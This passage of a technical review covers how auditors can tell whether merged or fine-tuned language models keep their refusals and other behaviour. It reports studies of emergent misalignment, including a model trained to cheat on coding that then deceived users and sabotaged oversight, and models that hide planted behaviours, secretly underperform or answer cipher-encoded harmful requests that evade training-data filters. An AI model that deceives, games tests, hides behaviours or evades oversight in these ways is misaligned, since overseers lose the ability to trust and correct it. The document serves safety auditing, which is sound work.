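Zhu also merged the six tasks with four methods and checked three measures of interference against the merges' performance. The first, the output ratio, is the distance between the merge's next-token probabilities and their additive prediction, divided by the distance between the merge and the base. The other two use activations. One is the distance between the merge and the single-task models, and the other is the size of the cross-term relative to the overall change.

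| Method | Output ratio | Distance from single-task models | Relative cross-term in activations | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 0.93 | 26.7 | 2.00 | 0.84 |
| Trimming small changes only | 0.77 | 31.2 | 2.22 | 0.73 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.64 | 38.1 | 2.33 | 0.42 |
| DARE | 0.68 | 44.7 | 2.37 | 0.18 |

Both activation measures ranked the methods correctly, but the output ratio made the best merge look like the worst. In Qwen2.5-7B, the activation measures again gave the same ranking as mathematics and code benchmarks, while the output ratio hardly differed between methods where performance had fallen furthest. A random ranking of four methods has a one in 24 chance of being correct, so the agreement between the two models is stronger evidence than either result alone.

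The relative cross-term ranks the methods correctly even though removing it repairs nothing, probably because larger weight changes produce both a larger cross-term and worse behaviour. The distance from the single-task models is more useful for an audit because it compares the merge with each parent and the auditor can calculate it separately for each behaviour's prompts.

The output ratio also depends on prompt format. In a two-task merge, wrapping code prompts in an instruction template cut the ratio from 6.9% to 0.3%. The template made the merged model differ far more from the base, which increased the denominator, but the interaction itself did not shrink nearly as much as the ratio. In a six-task merge, the ratio under the same template was 82%. An auditor should test prompts with and without the template, and report the numerator as well as the ratio.

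### Rounding error in activation differences

The cross-term is a small difference between large, nearly equal numbers, so rounding error can exceed it. In bfloat16, a common format with eight significant bits, numbers between 64 and 128 can only be multiples of 0.5. If the true activations are 100.0 in the base, 100.2 with A, 100.2 with B and 100.3 in the merge, the cross-term is −0.1. Rounding changes these activations to 100.0, 100.0, 100.0 and 100.5, which makes the cross-term +0.5.

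Zhu first estimated in bfloat16 how much each layer adds to the cross-term. The result was almost the same for every pair of tasks, which looked like a general law. When Zhu repeated the calculation with 32-bit weights and arithmetic, the estimates shrank to between 14% and 23% of their original size. Zhu attributes 75 to 90% of the original estimate to rounding error.

Zhu's checks are worth copying:

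1. Run all four models in 32-bit precision, including the weights.
2. Put the same model in all four places. The difference should be exactly zero, which shows that the runs are reproducible but not how small a difference they can detect.
3. Shift every stored activation up or down by half a rounding step and recalculate the cross-term. Ignore any layer where the real cross-term is no larger than the result. (This calculation needs 64-bit precision, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds the shifts away.)

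A plain difference between a base model and its successor is usually larger than a cross-term, but the same checks make sense there.

### Predicting collapse from the weights

Lee and colleagues try to predict collapse before anybody builds the merge. For each weight, they calculate the variance of the parents' changes. If A changes a weight by +0.004 and B changes it by −0.002, the mean is 0.001 and the variance is 0.000009. They average this over the MLP weights to get Ī, and the score for K parents is

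c √(Ī / K)

where c is a multiplier on the averaged task vector, by default 1/K. The researchers first scale the task vectors down to the size of the smallest. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the variances take about two minutes to calculate on an ordinary processor.

The researchers tested the score on 22 merges from four model families. Fifteen stayed within a point of the base model's average on six benchmarks or improved on it, and seven collapsed. A threshold of 0.0019 flagged five of the seven and none of the fifteen. They had predicted 14 of the outcomes in advance and were right about 12.

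The score is less general than these figures suggest. Four of the five merges it flagged include a Qwen2.5 code model, and the fifth is a pair that the researchers trained until they expected it to collapse. The score also missed a merge of the 7B code model with its own instruction-tuned version, even though that merge got only 39%, compared with 68% for the base. A high score is a good reason to expect trouble, but a merge with a low score can still perform badly.

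The size of the parents' changes separated the two groups about as well as their variance did (an AUC of at least 0.98). Contrary to expectation, harmless merges tended to have a larger share of conflicts between opposite signs, which TIES tries to resolve. As in Zhu's study, the size of the changes mattered more than the conflict between them.

The researchers' remedy, PRISM, averages the task vectors and then removes or shrinks most of the result. For the mathematics and code merge, it leaves an update only 2.2% as large as the plain average. The merge scores 67.8% on the six benchmarks, compared with 68.0% for the base. However, it solves only 30% of a set of harder mathematics problems, compared with 54% for the mathematics parent. Auditors can more easily show that such a merge is unchanged, partly because it keeps less of what the developer wanted from the parents.

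### Whether safety behaviour survives

Lee and colleagues did not measure safety behaviour. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, did so in a small instruction-tuned model, Gemma-3-1B-IT. They trained one parent to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. They trained the other to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm. Then they merged the two with equal weights in four ways:

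| Model | Refuses jailbreaks | Answers harmless prompts | Grades harm correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 28.7% | 92.9% | 0.3% |
| Refusal parent | 88.0% | 73.8% | 0.8% |
| Grading parent | 0.8% | 100.0% | 77.0% |
| Average | 81.1% | 81.0% | 12.7% |
| SLERP | 81.2% | 80.5% | 12.9% |
| TIES | 82.2% | 74.3% | 0.6% |
| DARE with TIES | 85.3% | 72.9% | 0.8% |

An auditor who compared the merges only with the base would see a large gain in safety and some loss of helpfulness. But the merges refuse jailbreaks 3 to 7 percentage points less often than the refusal parent. They have also lost most or all of the grading parent's skill, and they refuse 19 to 27% of harmless prompts, while that parent answers all of them.

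Choudhary and colleagues may overstate the result when they describe the low grades as a loss of recognition. Random guesses on a four-level scale would be right about 25% of the time, so models that score 13% or less are probably refusing or answering in the wrong format instead of misjudging the harm. A probe trained on the grading parent could help show whether the merged models still represent the level of harm.

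The refusals survived largely because the refusal parent had changed more. It was trained on 262,000 examples and the other parent on 9,000, and its task vector was four to five times as large in every layer. The two task vectors were almost perpendicular rather than opposed. When the researchers trained the refusal parent on only 9,000 examples, it refused 77% of jailbreaks by itself, and the merges refused between 29% and 69%. The first set of merges therefore does not show that refusals generally survive merging.

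Merging can also weaken safety training even when none of the parent models is harmful. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merges instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B back towards the models they came from. As the share of the original weights grew, safety scores on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, fell towards the original models' level, while scores for hazardous knowledge stayed roughly flat. The paper argues that such a merge is at least as safe as the original model, which anybody can already download. An auditor whose reference is the instruction-tuned model would still see a drop in safety on ToxiGen.

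Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied merges with a harmful parent. They used adapters that other researchers had trained on bad medical or financial advice, which had also made them misaligned on unrelated topics. They merged the medical adapter for Qwen2.5-14B with a benign one of the same size. With 40% of the weight on the benign adapter, the merge kept 10% of the misalignment on general questions but 37% of the bad medical advice. Across four harmful adapters and seven mixing weights, the general misalignment faded significantly faster than the bad advice in 22 of 28 cases and significantly slower in none. An auditor who asks only general questions could therefore find almost nothing wrong with a merge that still gives harmful medical advice.

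Merging two harmful parents preserved most of the general misalignment. An equal mix of the medical and financial adapters kept 95% of it in Qwen and 92% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 1% or less when one parent was benign. The two harmful parents had learned different topics but shared the general misalignment, so averaging did not dilute it.

Zhou and Rodolà also looked for an ability that only joint training produces. They tested whether adapters that answer questions about another model's activations could uncover a secret word that the other model had learned to hide. An adapter trained on two tasks together succeeded 23.7% of the time. Adapters trained on one task each reached at most 9.5%, and merges of them reached at most 12.6%. This is mildly reassuring about new abilities, but it is no evidence about lost refusals, which can result from just two small changes adding up.

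A refusal scorer has to check the whole answer. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes merged models that open with a refusal and then give part of the harmful answer. A scorer that checks only the first sentence would count these responses as refusals. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a merge's safety can vary with the capability involved, which an overall safety score would hide.

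### Heads, neurons and features in merges

In *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, an early study of features in merged models, Horn and Elliott (2024) trained a one-layer base model on English and Python. They fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on simple stories, then merged the two with SLERP. They trained a separate SAE on each model and treated two latents as the same feature if their activations had a correlation above 0.8.

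Each SAE had 16,384 latents, and 1,210 of the merged model's (about 7%) were traced to a parent. Of these, 481 came from the base model and 729 had appeared during fine-tuning. The merged model was 20% less accurate than each parent on that parent's own kind of text. The low share of matches may overstate how many features were lost, because two SAEs can divide the same activations into different latents. Running each parent's frozen SAE on the merged model avoids this problem.

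Larger models show why a match between components can mislead. In *One Model to Translate Them All?*, Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct for each direction of translation between English and each of four Indian languages, on 5 to 10 million sentence pairs. Merges of the four models that translate into English had an average BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) of 21 to 22, about twice the base model's 10.8. Merges of the four that translate from English scored only 0.3 to 3.6. In that direction, the base model scored 2.3 and the parent models scored 12.6 to 29.2 in their own languages.

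The parents used almost the same neurons in both directions. Gain and colleagues measured how often each MLP neuron was active and compared these rates between models. In the middle and upper layers, the cosine similarity was typically above 0.98, both for merges that worked and for merges that failed. The similarity is high partly because rates are never negative. Two unrelated sets of rates, spread evenly between 0 and 1, would have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

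A different measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), did separate the two cases. It compares the pattern of similarities among the same sentences in each model's activations, and 1 is a perfect match. At the last layer, on the translated text, the average CKA between parents was 0.78 to 0.89 for translation into English but 0.10 to 0.25 for translation from English. When translating from English, the same neurons were active in both parents, but their combined activity represented the text differently. Putting a target language's own upper layers back into the merge improved its translations, which supports this explanation. The base model's weakness also played a part, since merges for German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian, which it already translated better, scored close to the base on average.

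For each model, Choudhary and colleagues searched for a small set of attention heads that preserves the model's performance when every other head's output is replaced with its average. The grading parent's set had 76 of its 104 heads. The merged models' sets included 49 to 65% of those 76, but none of the merged models could grade well. The researchers conclude that a head can remain in place while its function is lost.

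The overlap is even weaker evidence than that, because random sets as large as the merges' sets (54 to 66 heads) would include 52 to 63% of the grading parent's heads. The search is also noisy. The average and the SLERP merge have almost identical weights, because SLERP reduces to a straight line when the parents are this close. Yet of the 30 heads that only the grading parent needed, the search kept 13 in one merge and 20 in the other. As with circuits, searching the same model again would show how much of such a difference is noise.

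### An order of checks

The cheapest checks come first, and the later ones depend on their results.

1. **Rebuild the merge.** The auditor needs the base, every parent, the method and the coefficients. If the rebuilt weights differ from the released ones by more than rounding (or DARE's random choices) can explain, the developer did something else as well. The auditor should also confirm that every parent descends from the same base.
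2. **Measure the task vectors.** Their sizes in each layer, the angles between them and the interference score take minutes. If one parent's task vector is several times larger than the others, its behaviour may dominate.
3. **Choose a reference for each behaviour.** For a skill the developer wanted from parent A, the reference is A. For refusals, it might be whichever of the base and the parents refuses most. The auditor should still report the comparison with every one of them.
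4. **Compare the outputs.** The base, each parent and the merge answer the same prompts, with and without the chat template, and the auditor applies the equivalence tests to each comparison. The prompts should include harmful requests, harmless ones that sound harmful, and questions on each parent's own topic.
5. **Find out whether a change is additive.** If the merge differs from its reference, the auditor builds the models with one scaled task vector each and calculates the additive prediction. For refusals, this should use the difference in logits between refusing and complying, since a refusal rate cannot go below 0% or above 100%. If the prediction already contains the change, smaller coefficients are the natural thing to try. With six parents, leaving out one at a time takes six more merges, whereas testing every combination takes 64 models.
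6. **Compare the components with each parent's.** The circuit or feature behind a behaviour may come from a parent and be missing from the base. The auditor measures the distance between the merge's activations and each parent's on the relevant prompts, in 32-bit precision, then patches the known components from each parent into the merge and measures the effect on the output.

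## When the components are shared and the behaviour still changes

The successor may behave differently even if an auditor finds every known component in it, with the same direction and activity. For example, suppose a component has an activity of 1.5 on a harmful request, and later layers multiply this by 2. The logit for refusing is then 3 higher than the logit for complying, so the model refuses.

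Fine-tuning could reverse this outcome without changing the component. If the later layers multiply its activity by −0.5 instead, the margin becomes −0.75. If they still multiply it by 2 but a new path through the model adds −4, the margin becomes −1.

| Model | Component's activity | Margin | Margin without the component | Component's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Successor with a changed later weight | 1.5 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
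| Successor with a new path | 1.5 | −1 | −4 | 3 |

Tests of overlap, direction and activity give the same result for all three models. Ablation reveals the changed weight, because removing the component used to lower the margin and now raises it. But it doesn't reveal the new path, because the component still contributes exactly 3. Running the component with everything else switched off also gives 3, so a test of the old circuit wouldn't detect the new path either.

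There are two more ways to hide a change in this toy model. The component could become active on requests where it used to be inactive, and an auditor who tried only other requests would miss this. Or the later weight could fall to 0.5 while a new path adds 2.25. The margin would still be 3 on requests that activate the new path, but only 0.75 on a request that does not. Researchers have found changes in real models that resemble each of the four.

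### A shared signal with a different effect

In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) studied how Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a Llama-based model for security work, decides whether a script is malicious. The scripts were in PowerShell, a language administrators use to manage computers. Harmless scripts contain many of the same commands as malicious ones, so Fetterman matched 293 pairs, each with one malicious and one benign script that shared a suspicious command. The pairs belonged to seven families, one for each command. Fetterman kept a pair only if the model already classified both scripts correctly.

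Path patching and ablation pointed to four attention heads in layer 12. Patching them lowered the average margin for "malicious" over "benign" from 4.71 to 0.89 and changed the verdict in 87 of the 293 pairs. Switching them off lowered the margin by 1.89. Patching left most verdicts unchanged, so other parts of the model must contribute too.

Fetterman compared this route with the one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and concluded that Foundation-Sec had inherited it. In both models, the same head in layer 0 picks up suspicious commands and the strongest later heads are in layer 12. The individual heads match less closely, with only two of Foundation-Sec's four heads among Llama's main three. Both models descend from the plain Llama 3.1 8B, so Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is not strictly Foundation-Sec's base model, and some of the differences could come from Llama's own instruction training.

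Tests on ordinary scripts did not reveal the problem. On 74 matched pairs, Foundation-Sec classified every script correctly, and Llama classified 95.3% correctly. Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts to change how the suspicious command looked without changing what the scripts did. Foundation-Sec called 19 of the 153 rewritten scripts benign, while Llama caught them all. The misses came from a few kinds of rewriting, some of which Foundation-Sec missed every time. Each of these kinds had only four to six scripts, so the results show that the weakness exists but not how common it is. Asking the model to judge each script by its overall purpose fixed one group of misses but created others.

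In the misses that Fetterman traced, the layer-12 heads still carried evidence that the script was malicious. Fetterman attributes the wrong verdict to the MLP layers, saying both that they reverse the heads' signal and that they add a competing signal that overrides it. These are different faults, like the changed weight and the new path in the toy model. The second seems more likely. Fetterman found the MLP contribution spread over layers 0 to 12, and all but the last of those MLP layers run before the four heads, so they cannot be reversing the heads' signal.

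Fetterman also developed a sign test that needs only the original scripts:

1. In each malicious script, replace the embeddings of the suspicious command with the average embedding of the whole vocabulary.
2. Measure how much the margin for "malicious" changes in each model.
3. Average the changes by family, and flag any family where the margin falls in Llama but rises in the fine-tuned model.

The margin usually falls, because the command is evidence of malice. For one family, whose command fetches files from the web, it fell by 1.60 in Llama but rose by 1.13 in Foundation-Sec. One simple rewrite of that command fooled Foundation-Sec on all four scripts Fetterman tried.

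This is an easy way to decide what to test first, but the evidence for it is weak. The margin rose on 14 of the family's 19 scripts (74%). If rises and falls were equally likely, at least one of seven families would show that many rises about 20% of the time. The other 15 misses came from three families that the test did not flag.

The direction of the effect is also puzzling, because removing the command makes Foundation-Sec more likely to classify a script as malicious. Hiding the command should do the same, yet the model classified the rewritten scripts as benign. Fetterman's explanation is that the rewriting also disrupts the evidence the model uses from the rest of the script. The sign test can therefore suggest that a command's role has changed, but it does not predict which way the verdict will change.

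For refusals, an auditor could neutralise the alarming words in harmful requests in the same way and compare how much the refusal margin changes in each model. The auditor could then write disguised requests, starting with the topics where the margin changes in opposite directions in the two models.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer case of one signal with two effects. The researchers studied backtracking, in which a model stops partway through its reasoning ("Wait...") and tries another approach, in Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned from it. They ran both models on the same reasoning texts. For each model, they averaged the layer 10 activations from shortly before each backtrack and subtracted the average over all the texts. The two resulting directions were related but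 not identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74, or an angle of about 42°.

Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack about as much as adding the reasoning model's own direction did, but neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model's direction did not simply raise the score of words like "wait", which suggests that later layers of the reasoning model had learned to respond to it.

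Comparing directions would not have revealed this difference, but steering both models with the same vector did. However, Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model, and the direction is only part of the mechanism. It was active in many places where the model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it.

### Changes outside the known component

A component can also change visibly without causing the change in behaviour. The months experiment in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, discussed earlier, is an example. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 36.3% of 1,074 questions like "What month is four months after June?", with offsets of up to 95 months.

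Earlier work showed that the model represents numbers partly as positions on circles. On a circle with period T, the number n sits at the angle 2πn/T, so 3, 13 and 23 share a position when T is 10. In Llama these positions are noisy. The researchers trained one LoRA adapter on the right answers, which raised accuracy to 71.9%. They trained another only to move the numbers closer to their ideal positions, without scoring its answers, and accuracy rose to 73.3%.

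Both adapters made the circles cleaner, but the cleaner circles don't seem to explain the better answers. The researchers took the fine-tuned model's positions on the circles for the starting month and the number of months to add, and patched them into the base model at layer 18. This barely helped (37.3%), and random directions did about as well.

To find the directions in which the two models' activations differed most, they then subtracted the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's on every question and applied SVD to the differences. With the second adapter as the source, patching the strongest direction alone raised accuracy to 49.2%. Patching the top 16 raised it to 68.9% and the top 64 to 73.0%, while patching 64 random directions left it at 37.2%.

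Further patches showed that the top 16 directions mainly carried the sum of the starting month's number and the months to add. When the researchers replaced the patched values with their average over all questions with the same sum, accuracy was still 60.5%. Averaging over questions with the same number of added months instead gave 22.2%, below the unpatched base model's accuracy. Training had made the representations of the two inputs cleaner and had improved the representation of the result in other directions. The cleaner inputs may still have helped earlier layers compute the better sum, since a patch at layer 18 comes too late to rule that out.

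A second task gave a similar result. The model had to break lines of text at a fixed width, and it tracked the character count along a spiral in its activations. Before fine-tuning, its average error was 13.5 characters. The two fine-tuned models had errors of 4.6 and 7.3, but patching in the spiral from either one lowered the original model's error only to 12.9.

Training on the circles barely changed the model's scores on broad benchmarks. Its MMLU score went from 65.4% to 65.5% and its GSM8K score from 52.5% to 52.0%. An auditor who wanted month addition to stay the same, and who checked only these benchmarks and the known circles, would have seen no sign that accuracy on that task had doubled.

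To check refusals for the same problem, the auditor can separately patch three sets of directions from the successor into the base model on harmful requests: the refusal direction alone, the 16 strongest difference directions, and 16 random directions. If only the strongest difference directions change the refusal rate, something outside the refusal direction is responsible.

### An old feature on new prompts

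The medical and financial adapters that were misaligned on unrelated topics are examples of emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for its cause inside GPT-4o, one of the company's chat models. They trained an SAE on the model's activations on pretraining text, then applied it without retraining it to the model before and after fine-tuning on incorrect advice or insecure code.

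They ran both versions on 44 questions that might bring out misaligned answers, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They took the 1,000 latents, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most and added each one's direction to the original model. They kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

The strongest latent, latent 10, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so the researchers named it "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. In the models they compared, the rise in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

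The latent was available before fine-tuning, and its direction affected behaviour in both versions. After fine-tuning, however, it became active when the model answered ordinary questions. An auditor who only looked up the latent in the old dictionary and confirmed that its direction still affected behaviour would have missed this change. Measuring the latent's activity on the 44 questions revealed the change.

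Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad examples in the training data. Latent 10 became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The early rise alone could be harmless, but results from another of their models support reading it as a warning. That model, trained to cheat on coding problems, also gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions and had a more active latent 10 than before. In other tests, it deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often.

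However, one latent does not cover every kind of bad behaviour. Adding latent 10 made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not make its answers less accurate, whereas adding a latent for sarcasm and satire made them less accurate. The ranking also considered only latents whose activity had risen. Falls matter at least as much in an audit of refusals, because a latent that used to detect harmful requests may have become less active. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) builds on this method but ranks both rises and falls, and gives priority to suppressed latents related to refusal and safety guidance. It also cancels out shifts caused only by the topic of the training data.

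### Similar answers from different mechanisms

Models can also reach similar refusal rates in different ways. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to teach three base models to refuse harmful requests: ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, training with written reasoning added before each answer, and ORPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They then extracted each model's refusal direction and patched its layers, heads and MLPs.

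The refusal directions of all the trained models moved away from the base model's and from one another. In every model family, ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO produced directions more similar to each other than to the direction produced by training with reasoning. The important components also differed. In Llama-3.1-8B, one head in layer 30 worked against refusal after all three methods, with effects of −0.33 after ordinary fine-tuning, −0.20 after training with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO. This head was the most important component after ordinary fine-tuning, but after training with reasoning an MLP in layer 31 had a much larger effect, +0.90 in favour of refusal.

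These models do not all behave alike, so the study does not show three mechanisms behind one behaviour. In Llama, for example, 34% of the attacks in one benchmark, StrongREJECT, succeeded after ordinary fine-tuning and only 1% after ORPO. The results for Qwen3-8B are more useful for an audit, because some of its versions look the same on one test and different on another:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | StrongREJECT attacks that succeed | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
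|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

On WildJailbreak, the model given ordinary fine-tuning and the one fine-tuned with reasoning score within about a point of each other. MLPs in the top layers promote refusal after ordinary fine-tuning, while one in layer 31 strongly suppresses it after fine-tuning with reasoning. The two models also treat harmless prompts very differently, which an auditor who tested only on WildJailbreak would have missed. The study does not establish that the MLPs cause this difference, but the mismatch between them would have been a good reason to run more tests.

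Some of the internal differences may come from the experimental method. The ORPO models were trained on different prompts, so the training objective was not the only thing that varied. When the researchers ran one Gemma model twice with the same settings, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. Resampling the prompts also changed the component rankings considerably for two Gemma models, one trained with ordinary fine-tuning and the other with ORPO (average rank correlations of 0.45 and 0.39). For those two models, a different ranking is weak evidence of a different mechanism.

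*Same Targets, Different Computation* offers a better-controlled example. It splits the base model and the successor into early and late layers and runs all four combinations. Let Y(early, late) be the margin of the successor's preferred token over an alternative. The interaction is

C = [Y(succ, succ) − Y(succ, base)] − [Y(base, succ) − Y(base, base)]

The first bracket measures how much the successor's late layers add when they receive input from its own early layers. The second measures how much they add when that input comes from the base model's early layers. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the first averaged 2.44 logits and the second 0.76, so C, the difference, was 1.68. The late layers' contribution depended heavily on the early layers they had been trained with.

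The paper then trained two kinds of successor to answer in four formats. One learned to respond to ordinary instructions, such as a request for JSON, and the other to made-up codes with the same meaning. Both had the same training answers, number of updates and LoRA settings. Both used the right format at least 99.8% of the time, but C was 5.56 logits higher with the codes in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 logits higher in Llama-3.1-8B. The difference was positive for all six pairs of training runs, ranging from 2.1 to 9.5 logits.

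In a test of their outputs, these successors would have scored equally well on the task. If a developer later merged them or fine-tuned them again, a change to the early layers would probably do more damage to the successor whose late layers depend more on the early ones. An auditor who expects further changes to a model therefore has reason to care about its mechanism even when its answers match.

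### What tests of effect can catch

These cases are a serious problem for an audit that only confirms the presence of components. Interventions can expose much more, provided that the auditor also measures what the rest of the model does. Let M be the margin for refusal on a prompt, R the margin after removing the component, and E = M − R the component's effect. The change from the base model to the successor then splits exactly into two parts:

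ΔM = ΔE + ΔR

In the toy model, the changed weight gives ΔE = −3.75 and ΔR = 0, and the new path gives ΔE = 0 and ΔR = −4. When a weaker component and a new path cancel, ΔM is zero, but ΔE is −2.25 and ΔR is +2.25. The auditor should run an equivalence test on both ΔE and ΔR, because testing only ΔE misses the new path and testing only ΔM misses the changes that cancel. Changes on different prompts can also cancel, so the auditor should check the spread of each part as well as its average.

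Applying this test to the four layer-12 heads on the scripts that fooled Foundation-Sec would help show whether the model reverses their signal or overrides it. If removing the heads makes a script look less malicious to the model, they still signal maliciousness as before, and something else outweighs them. Backup heads make the result harder to interpret because they respond to the removal, which changes R.

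An intervention can also damage the model too much for the result to be informative. When Nguyen and colleagues added the refusal direction to the version of Llama with ordinary fine-tuning, the model's accuracy on 200 MMLU questions fell from 35.5% to 16.5% at a strength of 5 and to zero at 10. A change in refusals at those strengths may just mean that the model has stopped working properly. The auditor should use the smallest strength that has a clear effect in the base model and check performance on an unrelated task at that strength.

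### Changes that need the right prompt

Tests of effect, like other checks of activations, cover only the prompts the auditor runs. Both ΔE and ΔR may be zero on all of them if a later layer processes a component differently only after a secret phrase, or if an old feature becomes active only in a situation nobody tested.

The fine-tuning data can help an auditor who has it. Wang and colleagues repeated the first step of their search without the 44 questions, ranking latents by how much their activity changed on the fine-tuning data alone. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100 of the 2.1 million. An auditor who read the texts behind those 100 latents might well have guessed what to test. However, the researchers do not know how well this approach would work for the next step, showing that a latent causes the bad behaviour. They also describe their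 case as relatively easy, with a short fine-tune and a prominent problem that other researchers had already identified.

An auditor without the fine-tuning data can calculate the average difference between the two models' activations on ordinary text, which may hint at what the fine-tuned model was trained on. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tests how much a fine-tuned model relies on this average difference by replacing its activations along that direction with the base model's. In Gemma 3 1B, replacing activations along any direction was disruptive, but replacing them along the average difference raised the error on fine-tuning data much more than the control replacements did.

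Disguised requests are more ordinary than secret triggers but can be just as easy to miss. For three of the four families of scripts in which Fetterman found misses, neither accuracy on the original scripts nor the sign test indicated a problem, and the failures appeared only after Fetterman rewrote the commands.

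## Testing the audit on models with known changes

A careless auditor may report "no change" for every model, so a correct report on an unchanged model doesn't show that the auditor was careful. Distinguishing careful auditors from careless ones requires giving them models with known changes and counting how many the audit misses.

### Measuring misses and false alarms

For the chat model fine-tuned on arithmetic, the test could work like this:

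1. A colleague makes the planted models. Each gets the arithmetic training plus one extra change, such as refusing less often in general, complying with disguised requests only, or complying after a secret phrase.
2. The colleague plants each kind of change in several sizes, for example falls of 5, 10 and 30 points in the refusal rate, and measures the size actually achieved.
3. The colleague adds controls, which get harmless training and still refuse as often as the base model, within the tolerance.
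4. The auditor fixes all thresholds, receives the models in random order under neutral names, and gives a verdict on each.
5. The two then calculate the miss rate (the share of planted models that the auditor called unchanged) and the false alarm rate (the share of controls that the auditor called changed). They report inconclusive verdicts separately.

Suppose the auditor catches 18 of 20 planted changes. The measured miss rate is 10%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 31.7%. An audit that misses 30% of changes would still catch at least 18 of 20 about once in 28 attempts. Catching all 20 would only show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 14%. To get that upper limit below 5%, the auditor would have to catch 59 out of 59.

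Training 59 test models is practical if the models are small. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) took about 125 minutes on one H100 graphics processor to train each of their 8-billion-parameter test models. At that rate, 59 would take about 120 hours. But the figure of 59 assumes that the tests are independent, and 59 variants of one change would mostly show how well the audit catches that change.

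The more changes the audit misses, the weaker a pass is as evidence that a model still behaves as before. Suppose one successor in five has changed, and the audit wrongly flags 10% of unchanged models. If the audit misses 10% of the changed models, 2.7% of the models that pass have changed, compared with 7.7% if it misses 30%.

Papers don't always use these terms the same way. In their tests of Delta-Crosscoder, for example, Kassem and colleagues use "false positives" to mean planted changes that a method failed to find.

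### An audit with harmless controls

Many tests of auditing tools include no harmless models, so they cannot measure false alarms. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) included five harmless models, fine-tuned on data such as general instructions, protein questions and text in Kashmiri. They also made eight harmful models, using attacks that a filter does not catch when it checks training examples one at a time. One attack teaches a model to answer harmful requests written in a cipher.

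The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, which gave each model a risk score from 0 to 10. It audited every model 20 times with each set of tools. The table gives the share of harmful audits it flagged, with the threshold set to allow a given rate of false alarms:

| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard safety benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
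| The fine-tuning data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Questions, data and a benchmark adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these except the standard benchmark, plus data summaries and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

With the last set of tools, the auditor flagged harmful models in 56.2% of their audits, at a false alarm rate of 1%. If one model in five were harmful, a model that passed at that threshold would have about a 10% chance of being harmful, down from 20%. But the 1% rate comes from a single false alarm in 100 audits of harmless models, and a threshold strict enough to exclude it cuts detection to 6.2%. Those 100 audits also cover only five models, so the false alarm rate for other harmless models could be quite different.

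Some of the "false alarms" may have been correct, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident.

None of these tools examined internal components. Most of the benefit came from reading the training data and then testing the model in the way the data suggested, which an auditor without the data cannot do.

Human auditors also find decoys difficult. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which two of five models deliberately underperformed on certain tasks and the other three were harmless. The auditing team classified only one of the five correctly.

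### Which tools helped in AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared internal and behavioural tools on 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained models either on chat transcripts that demonstrate it or on synthetic documents that describe it. They then used one of two methods to train the models not to admit the behaviour.

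An investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and could use one additional tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were behavioural. Each used a second language model to write many varied prompts, then collected the answers:

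- Continuing raw text without the chat format: 58.0%
- Writing the user's next message instead of the assistant's: 53.2%
- Continuing an answer whose first words the tool had supplied: 51.6%

When the agent had to write the prompts for these techniques itself, they did no better than chat.

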